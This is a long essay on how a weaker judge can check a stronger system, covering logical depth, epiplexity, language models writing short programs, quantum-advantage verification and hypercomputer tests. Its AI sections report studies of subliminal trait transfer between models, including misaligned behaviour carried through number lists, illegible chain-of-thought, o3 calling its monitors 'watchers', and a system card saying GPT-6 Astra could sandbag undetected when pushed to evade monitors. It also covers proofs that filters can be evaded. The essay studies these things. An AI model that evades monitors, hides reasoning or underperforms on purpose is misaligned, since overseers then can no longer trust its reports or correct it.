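A string is deep only if it has short programs and all of them are slow. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are almost certainly shallow too, because their shortest program is little more than a list of the tosses. Suppose a prover starts a row of a million cells with a single 1, runs a simple rule for a trillion steps and publishes the final row. If the rule has no shortcut, every short program for that row has to make about 10¹⁸ cell updates, which takes 32 years at a billion a second. To an observer with only a day to examine it, the row may look like noise. An observer who also had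 the program could read it in a minute but could not confirm that it produces the row.

Bennett thought of depth as a trace of an object's past. If a computer ran random coin tosses as a program, it would have a tiny chance of producing a given deep string. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains that most of that chance would come from slow computations. A long calculation is therefore a much likelier origin for the string than a quick one. In Bennett's words, quoted in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), deep objects contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

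Strings can also look random without being deep. A million bits of AES output are shallow, because a program that contains the key can print them in milliseconds. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett's informal example of a deep sequence was the digits of π, even though a program can compute them in polynomial time. Whether a program counts as slow depends on how much computation the observer can do.

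No program can calculate logical depth for every string, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out. Some researchers instead use the time a computer takes to decompress a compressed copy of the string, but that time can reflect only the patterns the compressor found.

### Structure within a time limit

Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth both refer to the shortest programs that exist, even if the observer could never run them. Finzi and colleagues start from the observer's time limit T. They take data X from some random source and consider only programs P that, within T steps, can both generate samples and calculate the probability P(X) of any given sample. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

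|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

This is a two-part code. The first part is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data given the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the second part, calculated with P*, is the data's time-bounded entropy.

For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best program is a short one that encodes the 90% probability. The epiplexity is therefore small, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits. English text has more epiplexity, because a long program that captures spelling and grammar saves more bits in encoding the text than it adds to the program's length.

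Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator with a random seed has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. If the observer is also given the seed, it can predict the entire output. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated markets. A risk model can learn a lot from simulated crises, but if it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices given that code can collapse.

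Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler method, they plot the network's prediction error during training and measure the area between this curve and its final level. In a more rigorous method, they train one network on samples from another and add up the differences between their predictions. The second method's estimates are typically several times smaller but rank datasets in much the same way.

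One experiment trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, and both its entropy and its epiplexity were low. Rule 30 had maximum entropy but epiplexity close to zero, because the networks learned nothing useful. Rule 54 had medium entropy and high epiplexity. The three programs are almost the same length, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much an observer can learn from its output.

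More computing power can also reduce the structure that an observer finds. In another test with Rule 54, the estimated epiplexity first rose with the computing budget, probably because the networks learned to recognise shapes that travel through the pattern and collide. Beyond a certain budget, a network could simulate the rule step by step, and the estimate dropped abruptly. High epiplexity can therefore mean that the observer is too weak to use the simple explanation.

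Missing information can have a similar effect. When Finzi and colleagues hid h bits of a 32-cell starting row from a network that had to predict Rule 30's output four steps later, the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with h, and the epiplexity grew too. Networks that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves had to work out how the game got there, and they had higher epiplexity than networks that saw the moves first. After further training, they were as good as the moves-first networks at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

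The team also compared natural data, using networks of up to 160 million parameters and about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, and most of this random information was the exact values of pixels.

Epiplexity measures how much structure data contain, but not what that structure is or whether it is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that data with higher epiplexity need not improve performance on any particular task. Estimates of epiplexity also depend on the kind of network and how well it was trained, so a low estimate cannot establish that data are random. So far, the theory guarantees only a small amount of structure. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data sources whose epiplexity grows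 at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, this lower bound is only about 20, up to a constant factor.

### Asking language models for the shortest program

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of bytes. Some sequences were 128-byte pieces of audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Others were synthetic, averaging 76 bytes, and came from randomly generated programs that combined simple operations such as counting up, repeating and interleaving. A model's program counted as correct only if it printed the exact sequence within five seconds.

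GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote correct programs for 44.7% of the synthetic sequences and for between 36% and 84% of the natural ones, depending on the type. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so for 33.3% of the synthetic sequences and between 6.5% and 36% of the natural ones. Even the correct programs were, on average, longer than the same data compressed with gzip, a standard compression tool. When Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs for natural data, they found that more than 95% just repeated the input in some form.

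The team also trained a small model, SeqCoder-8B, on a million synthetic examples. It solved 92.5% of the synthetic sequences with programs that averaged 56% of the gzip size, but almost none of the natural ones. Its failure on natural sequences is hard to judge because nobody knows how short a program for 128 bytes of speech could be.

Models did better when they were given a task description. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2025) tested them on code golf, in which programmers solve a set task in as few characters as possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its shortest solutions in Python and C++ ranked, on average, at the 71st percentile of human entries.

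All these scores come from models well over a year old. The public leaderboard of *The KoLMogorov-Test* lists gzip and the models from the original paper, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models.

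## Random-looking output that carries information the judge cannot read

A judge who finds no pattern in a string has learned little about whether it means something to someone else. An encrypted email looks like noise to anyone without the key. Output can also look like noise when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Efficient signals look like noise

In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the average information in a message as

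S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message. S is largest when all messages are equally likely. An efficient code therefore leaves nothing predictable in the signal, because a predictable symbol takes up space without adding information. If an ideal code compressed the tosses of the 90%-heads coin from the previous section, the result would look like fair coin tosses to anyone who didn't know the code.

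In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore extend this result to light and radio waves, asking how much information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of power. Shannon's formula for information has the same form as the physics formula for entropy, so physicists already knew the solution. The most informative radiation has the spectrum of a black body, which is the glow an object gives off because of its temperature. A receiver who doesn't know the code can't tell the signal from that glow, because the most efficient encoding leaves no regularity to give it away. If the transmitter and receiver each measure one square metre and are a metre apart, one watt can carry at most 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second. By the same formulas, the signal would look like the glow of an object at about −187 °C.

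Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment, since it sets an upper limit without showing how to reach it. It also assumes that the receiver can record the position or direction of every photon. Most receivers record only energy and timing, and the best signal for them has a different spectrum that is easy to distinguish from ordinary thermal radiation. An outsider might then notice the signal without being able to read it. Real senders also add redundancy to protect their messages from errors, and an outsider can look for that pattern.

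### Traits passed on through numbers

Sometimes another AI model can pick up information from random-looking data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published an extended version of their paper in April 2026. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and trained a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked about their favourite animal, students mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

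Harmful behavior transferred as well as harmless preferences. Nature Asia (2026) explains in a Japanese press summary that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Transfer happened mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. This suggests that the numbers pass on the trait only when the student's starting weights are much like the teacher's. However, similar starting weights may not be strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning*, a summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, reports that the version of the paper published in *Nature* also found transfer between models with different starting weights, in an experiment on images of handwritten digits.

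Filtering the data by meaning failed because the numbers had no relevant meaning. An inspector who also has the models can do better. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) where the teacher and student models made different predictions. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

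Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while the one for dolphins did not transfer. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. LoRA may not explain the original results with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

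The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also mattered. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues then trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, Qwen mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under its default prompt. This makes the channel unreliable for anyone who wants to plant a trait in a model. It also makes the trait harder to detect, because a test with the default prompt would have suggested that training had made Qwen less likely to mention wolves.

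### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Reasoning models write a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Some of it makes no sense to people. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding that the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in such reasoning as in web text. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, against 0.016% for GPT-5, though the foreign words often made sense in context.

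It is less clear how common illegible reasoning is in other companies' models. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 hard science questions and had GPT-4o grade how illegible its reasoning was. The average score was 4.3, and 29% of samples scored above 7. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with another company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.3, no sample scored above 5, and accuracy rose from 37% to 41%. Most of the gibberish seems to have come from a badly configured server, and Jose agreed that this contaminated the results. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also found no gibberish when it repeated the R1 test. It adds that AI graders mark reasoning as less legible when it merely switches language or shows confusion, even though a monitor could still follow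 it.

There is little good evidence on whether illegible text helps a model reach its answer. On the questions where R1's reasoning was most garbled, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the other company's servers. Garbled reasoning was therefore worse than clear reasoning, but as Jose points out, it might still be better than none. Jose's study also cut off the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, where it became illegible, and accuracy fell. But the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible part helped.

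Researchers disagree about why o3 wrote this way. One explanation is that its wording drifted because training rewarded correct answers and nothing kept the language close to ordinary English. Another is that the odd words happened to appear in successful attempts, so training reinforced them along with everything else. A researcher who studied o3's training says that the endless repetitions came almost entirely from later safety training, although the meanings of words had already drifted by then. Sceptics think a model's style depends largely on the text it first learned from, and note that many models more capable than o3 reason in fairly plain English. The usual reply is that developers may have trained those models to be readable. Outsiders can't check this, and one sceptic objects that a theory that can explain both clear and garbled reasoning predicts very little.

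Ordinary words with changed meanings may be a bigger problem for a judge than obvious gibberish. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that during training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean whatever was monitoring or grading it. They noticed this only after extensive manual review. Reasoning that reads well may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that the usual training gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning.

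Stronger models may also be harder for weaker ones to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how well weak models could complete tasks when given unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones. Across 85,000 samples, the reasoning of the best-performing models was among the least useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but this is only mildly reassuring because a monitor that can't read a hidden message may also fail to notice it.

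### Why a weaker filter can fail

Cryptography gives a more general reason to doubt such monitors. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that screen the prompts sent to a model or its answers. The filter's builders can query the model freely, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filtering prompts. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that there is a wide variety of innocent prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. If the filter lets through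 99% of innocent prompts, it must let through very nearly 99% of the harmful ones. This is because the model has enough computing time to work out a meaning that the filter cannot.

Using a stronger filter does not easily solve the problem. Ball and colleagues argue that if a trusted filter were as capable as the model, people could use the filter instead of the untrusted model. They also show that even a polynomial-time filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the model shares a secret with malicious users. This version of the result needs a weaker cryptographic assumption.

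A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For every model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers are harmful under some measure of harm. No polynomial-time filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if it has more computing time than the models. Neither the models nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, which stands for what happens when someone acts on an answer in the real world.

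These theorems show only that some models would defeat the filters. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had seemed far-fetched. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but a filter that fails against a purpose-built model may still catch most harmful requests to an ordinary one. The theorem about answers also matters only where harm is hard to recognise, since a filter can recognise plain instructions for a bomb as easily as the user can.

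### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Nief and colleagues used such access on a small scale, though they already knew which trait to look for. They switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual words of the prompt, and having it on only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the subliminal effect.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, describes a more ambitious plan to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Tests on samples can miss a failure that is very rare or happens only outside tests, so ARC's rule is never to assume that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles what ARC has observed.

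The post illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose that of 1,000 numbers picked at random, 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, for a total of 60. Ordinary sampling would divide this total by 1,000 and give an estimate of 0.06. ARC's method starts from an estimate of zero, on the assumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to each other. The 1,000 known scores then raise the estimate by only 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero, so ARC's method does better here. It could do very badly if the assumption were false, but ARC hopes that someone could then find the structure behind the failure and build it into the estimate.

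So far, ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It uses the network's weights to estimate the average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. It does this by calculating the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. On average over networks with random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. ARC conjectures that a method at least as good as sampling exists for every type of network.

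This is a long way from predicting how often a chatbot would cause a disaster. Trained networks have structure that networks with random weights lack, and the researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure in an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs. It hopes one day to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

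Cryptography may limit this approach too. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no observer with limited computing power could tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them might reveal no more than querying the model. ARC proposes watching the training process and recording new structure as it forms, but a judge who receives only the finished model can't do that.

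## Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Measuring n of them gives a string of n bits, and the program, called a circuit, determines only how likely each string is. To calculate those probabilities, an ordinary computer may have to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵ for 53 qubits. The strings look like coin tosses, and it is hard to check with an ordinary computer whether they come from the right distribution.

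Physicists turned this into a test called random circuit sampling. They choose a circuit at random, run it many times and collect the strings. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, admits that the task is nearly useless in itself. The test is meant to demonstrate quantum advantage, which means doing something no ordinary computer can do in practice.

### Scoring the strings

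A typical random circuit makes some strings several times likelier than others, so a working machine should print the likely ones more often. The linear cross-entropy score measures whether it does:

F = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1.

The ideal probability of a string is the chance that a perfect machine would print it. Suppose a three-qubit circuit gives the eight possible strings ideal probabilities of 42%, 19%, 15%, 9%, 6%, 5%, 2% and 2%. Someone who guesses uniformly picks each string an eighth of the time, so the average ideal probability of the guesses is 12.5%, and F = 8 × 0.125 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine prints the first string 42% of the time, the second 19%, and so on. The average ideal probability of its outputs is 0.42² + 0.19² + ... + 0.02² = 0.25, so F = 8 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.

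Another three-qubit circuit could give a perfect machine a score well above or below 1, but in large random circuits the probabilities almost always spread out in the same way. If z is a string's ideal probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, the share of strings with a given z falls off as e⁻ᶻ. The average z over all strings is then 1. A perfect machine produces each string in proportion to its z, so the average over its output is 2. The score is the average z minus 1, which gives 0 for uniform random guessing and 1 for a perfect machine.

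A machine that works properly 10% of the time and prints noise otherwise scores about 0.1. With N strings, the standard deviation of a low score is about 1/√N, so it takes about 6 million strings to put a score of 0.002 five standard deviations above zero.

A high score doesn't prove that the strings have the right distribution. In the example, a machine that always printed the 42% string would score 2.36, far more than a perfect quantum computer. *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018) gives a subtler counterexample, a distribution that scores almost perfectly but can be arbitrarily far from the ideal one. The test relies on the belief that likely strings are hard to find without a quantum computer.

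### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

The checker needs ideal probabilities to calculate F, and these soon become impractical to compute as circuits grow. Hangleiter estimates that computing a single probability for the 53-qubit circuit Google ran in 2019 takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations. That is at least 32 years at a billion operations a second, though only seconds on the largest supercomputers. No one has been able to calculate F directly for the bigger circuits that followed.

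Experimenters instead estimate it by scoring smaller circuits and extrapolating, or by running circuits of the same size with extra structure that makes them easy to simulate. A team at the company Quantinuum also ran its circuits forwards and then backwards and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state. The estimated scores are low because errors accumulate. In Google's 2019 experiment, each measurement had an error rate of about 4%, so the chance of getting all 53 right was only 11%, before counting errors in the gates, the elementary operations that make up a circuit.

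Hangleiter argues that the estimates are trustworthy because several methods agree, and because researchers later computed the 2019 score and it matched the estimate. This is good evidence if the supplier is honest and the machine is only noisy. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects that a dishonest supplier could simulate the small circuits on an ordinary computer, and good results on them would then be no evidence about the large ones. The objection seems right to me only for dishonest suppliers, and few people suspect the laboratories of fraud.

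### From 10,000 years to minutes

In 2019, Google's quantum chip took 200 seconds to produce samples that the company estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, point out that this estimate was for one particular algorithm, not a lower bound for all algorithms. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer would need two and a half days. Improved methods then cut the time to days on a small cluster of GPUs, then hours, then minutes, and eventually produced better samples faster than the chip had.

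Hangleiter notes that the 2019 experiment is still the only large random-circuit experiment that anyone has simulated. Later ones used up to 98 qubits. Many of his colleagues seem unaware that these haven't been simulated. In his informal poll of people in the field, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage.

An ordinary computer can try to match a quantum computer's score by simulating the circuit or by spoofing. A spoofing algorithm adds noise at well-chosen places to break the circuit into smaller pieces, which take little computation to simulate. The result barely resembles the correct quantum state but still earns a positive score. With each extra layer of gates, the best known spoofers lose about 33–39% of their score, while the Google experiments and similar ones in China lost about 18–33%. So the experiments currently keep more of their score per layer,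 but nobody has proved that a better spoofer couldn't match them.

None of this matters for a task like factoring, where a quantum computer's answer would be as easy to check as Weis's factors of RSA-896. But factoring numbers of cryptographic size would take thousands of error-corrected qubits and billions of operations, far more than any existing machine can manage. A less demanding approach is to plant a secret in a random-looking circuit, such as one string that is much likelier than the rest. The verifier knows which string to look for, and a faker would almost never guess it. But the secret has to stay hidden from someone who can read the circuit, and researchers have found ways to extract it from the best-known scheme of this kind and from a later variant.

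### Certified randomness

A short deadline can make up for a check that takes a lot of computation. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) used a short deadline to get random bits from a remote machine they did not have to trust. The usual statistical tests could not have shown that the bits were random, because a pseudorandom generator passes them too.

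In an experiment published in *Nature*, a client generated fresh 56-qubit circuits and sent them over the internet to a Quantinuum machine, which had to return one string per circuit within 2.2 seconds on average. Simulating one circuit exactly would have taken 100.3 seconds on all of Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The client collected 30,010 strings at an average of 2.154 seconds each, then picked 1,522 at random and computed their ideal probabilities. This work was spread over four supercomputers and was equivalent to about 42 hours on all of Frontier. The score calculated from these probabilities was 0.32, just above the required 0.3.

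A cheater with a computer four times as powerful as Frontier could have done only about 9% of each simulation in the time allowed, which would earn a score of about 0.09. To pass, it would have needed some strings from a real quantum computer. Liu and colleagues calculate that at least 1,297 of the strings must have come from one, allowing for a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled. This guarantees 71,313 bits of entropy, or unpredictability, from which they extracted 71,273 nearly perfect random bits. The proof doesn't rule out that the other 96% of the strings were simulated.

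At the same one-in-a-million level, the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing against a cheat with six times Frontier's computing power. It also assumes that the server either runs the quantum computer honestly or uses known simulation methods, so a good spoofing algorithm would undermine it. The thresholds were also so tight that an honest server would have failed the test about half the time. Liu and colleagues say that these limits rule out immediate practical use.

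Still, the cheat's computing power matters only until the deadline. A much faster computer built later doesn't make the earlier bits predictable in advance. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) removes another weakness by letting the client start with weakly random bits of its own instead of perfectly random ones.

### Mahadev's protocol

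Cryptography can replace both the deadline and the supercomputer. In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed how an ordinary computer can check any computation by a single quantum computer, as long as the quantum computer can't break a certain kind of encryption.

A simpler test from the same period, which only shows that a machine is quantum, contains the main idea. The verifier publishes a function that gives every output y for exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁. The verifier has a secret key that reveals both, but without the key no one can feasibly find such a pair. The prover applies the function to all possible inputs in a quantum superposition, measures the output and sends y. Its qubits are then in a superposition of x₀ and x₁. The verifier now asks one of two questions at random:

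- What is one of the two inputs?
- Which non-zero string d marks an even number of the positions where the two inputs differ?

For example, the inputs 0110 and 1011 differ in positions 1, 2 and 4. The string 1100 has a 1 in two of these positions and passes, while 1000 has a 1 in only one of them and fails.

A quantum computer can answer either question by choosing how to measure its qubits, but the measurement destroys what it would need to answer the other. If the prover were an ordinary program, someone could copy it after it sent y and ask each copy a different question. Together, the answers would reveal an input and a fact about how it differs from its partner, a combination the encryption is supposed to hide. So a prover that keeps passing must be doing something quantum.

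Mahadev's protocol uses such functions to make the prover commit to a quantum state before it knows how the verifier will ask it to measure that state, so it can't tailor the state to the measurement. The verifier chooses the state so that simple measurements would expose a false claim about the computation. The protocol is an interactive proof whose soundness depends on a cryptographic assumption. A verifier can avoid that assumption by using two entangled provers that cannot communicate.

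These tests are hard for the prover to run. Hangleiter estimates that even the simpler ones, when made large enough that ordinary computers couldn't fake the results, need about as many qubits and operations as factoring. He hopes that machines with about 100 error-corrected qubits can run something in between, but nobody has yet found a scheme that needs few enough qubits and operations and is also convincingly secure.

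### A number that another machine can reproduce

Google took a different approach in 2025 with an experiment called Quantum Echoes. Its output is a single number per circuit, so two working machines should agree. In the basic version, the machine runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the two runs would cancel and the result would be exactly 1, but with it the result depends on the details of the circuit. The harder, second-order version runs the circuit forwards and backwards twice.

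*Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that the second-order measurement on 65 qubits took 2.1 hours per circuit and would take an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long. Google called the result verifiable. Its head of quantum engineering, Hartmut Neven, explained in The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Shows 13,000× Speedup Over World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2025) that one can check it by repeating the computation on another quantum computer or by comparing a prediction with an experiment on a physical system.

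Checking one quantum computer against another is a weaker check than Mahadev's, since someone with only an ordinary computer can't do it, and two similar machines might share an error. But scientists check most measurements this way, and it gets easier as more good quantum computers are built.

The estimate of 3.2 years could fall, as the estimate of 10,000 years did. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, tested a method that had been used to refute earlier claims of quantum advantage. With moderate computing resources, it failed on as few as 23 qubits. However, they work at Google, and the failure of one method is weak evidence that others would fail. Lewis, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D*, proved that an ordinary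 computer can efficiently approximate the basic version when the qubits form a line. Their proof doesn't cover the second-order version on a two-dimensional chip, but nobody has proved that version hard for an ordinary computer.

### Built-in certificates in 2026

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a way to check a hard circuit without simulating it. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate quickly. This lets the team measure the circuit's fidelity, a score from 0 to 1 for how close the machine's state is to the intended one. Extra qubits detect errors during each run, and the team discards any run with a detected error. The team then adds T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where they don't disturb the error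 checks.

The Clifford version had a fidelity of 0.38 on 64 qubits. Martiel and colleagues calculated that the T gates could lower this by only about 0.01. After allowing for statistical error, they certified a fidelity of at least 0.349 for the hard circuit. The certificate assumes a broad but specific kind of noise and an honest experimenter. Hangleiter points out that anyone could easily fake samples that pass tests like these.

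Classical simulations soon cast doubt on the hardness claim. Other researchers simulated an earlier version, with its qubits in a line, using about 159 GPU-hours, and confirmed the team's fidelity estimate. Martiel and colleagues then arranged the qubits in a ring. Qiu and colleagues matched that experiment on eight GPUs, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908, in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. They also simulated a related 70-qubit experiment exactly in 21 minutes. The experimenters had estimated that this could take up to 10²⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

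Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to its error checks. Good checks leave few places for T gates early in the circuit, so 278 of the 314 ended up in the last ten layers, where they make simulation only slightly harder. IBM's team responded with a circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half. That circuit is beyond Qiu and colleagues' simulation methods, but its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues stress that this trade-off is not a general law, and that a circuit with a strong certificate and many early T gates may be possible.

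Swayne (2026) reports in *Game On* that Quantinuum researchers made another attempt in September, demonstrating a growing quantum advantage in a game that can be verified efficiently.

### Applying these methods to other strong systems

In the IBM case, independent checks confirmed that the machine had run its circuit with the claimed fidelity but refuted the claim that no ordinary computer could do the same. These two kinds of claim need separate evidence for any strong system. A certificate can settle whether the system performed as claimed, but a claim that no ordinary computer could match it covers every method anyone might invent, and such claims have often proved wrong since 2019.

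Random spot checks can also be used to judge other strong systems. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the server could not predict which 1,522 strings the client would check, so it could not reserve its effort for those. Extrapolating from small circuits lacks this protection, because a machine can detect a circuit's size and perform correctly only on circuits small enough for the checker to simulate. The same problem arises whenever a judge tests a strong system on easy tasks and trusts it on hard ones.

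The scoring is much harder to transfer. Someone checking a quantum computer knows the circuit, and quantum theory gives the exact probability of every string, even if calculating it takes years. Random circuits of different sizes also resemble one another, and physicists can measure the error rate of each gate separately. Someone judging a business plan or a long-range forecast from a stronger system has no formula for the right answer, so more computing time alone would not produce a score.

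## Testing a machine that claims unlimited computing power

An ordinary computer could calculate everything a quantum computer does, given enough time. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out that visitors, perhaps from another planet, will one day hand over a more powerful device, one that "computes" a non-computable function. A halting oracle would be such a device. Anyone who accepted it as genuine would be accepting its answers to infinitely many questions.

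Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* describes one way such a device might work, using an idea that goes back to the mathematician Hermann Weyl. The machine takes half a minute for its first step, a quarter of a minute for the next, then an eighth, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one minute. It could run a program through all those steps and then report whether the program ever stopped. Svozil knows of no accepted physical principle that forbids this outright. But the 150th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists don't expect current theories to hold at that scale.

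Because the testers may not know how the device works, Leitsch and colleagues treat it as a black box. Testers can type in questions, read the answers and time them, but they can't look inside.

### What an exam can show

The claim may be only about speed. Leitsch and colleagues call a box a "weak" hypercomputer if it computes something Turing machines can also compute, but faster than any of them could. Testers could give it long logical formulas and check the solutions it returns. That would show that the solutions are right, but not that the box always works in polynomial time, which is a claim about formulas of every length. Any finite list of timings fits some polynomial, so testers would need to know something about the polynomial in advance, such as its highest power. Testing the box on randomly chosen formulas would also show only how it performs on average.

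Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing a machine said to solve the halting problem on a mix of programs, some already known to halt and others known to run forever, preferably with proofs. One wrong answer refutes the claim that the machine is always right. If all the answers are right and the machine takes no longer on programs with long proofs than on those with short ones, it at least behaves differently from an ordinary program that searches for proofs.

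Twenty correct answers in a row would rule out coin tossing, which succeeds less than once in a million attempts, but not an ordinary computer. For any finite exam, some lookup table contains all the right answers, and a table for a thousand yes-or-no questions needs only a thousand bits. Response time is weak evidence too, because a dishonest seller can make the box wait an hour before every answer. A second box from the same seller might repeat the first one's mistakes.

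Svozil speculates that testers can verify nothing harder than NP-complete problems. This seems too pessimistic, since interactive proofs let a weak verifier check answers to some problems that are probably harder. One example is deciding which player can force a win at chess on ever larger boards, if the number of moves allowed grows only polynomially with the size of the board. But interactive proofs don't extend to the halting problem.

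### An impostor with a time limit

Suppose the box contains an ordinary computer that runs each program for up to N steps. If the program stops within N steps, the box prints "halts". Otherwise it prints "never halts".

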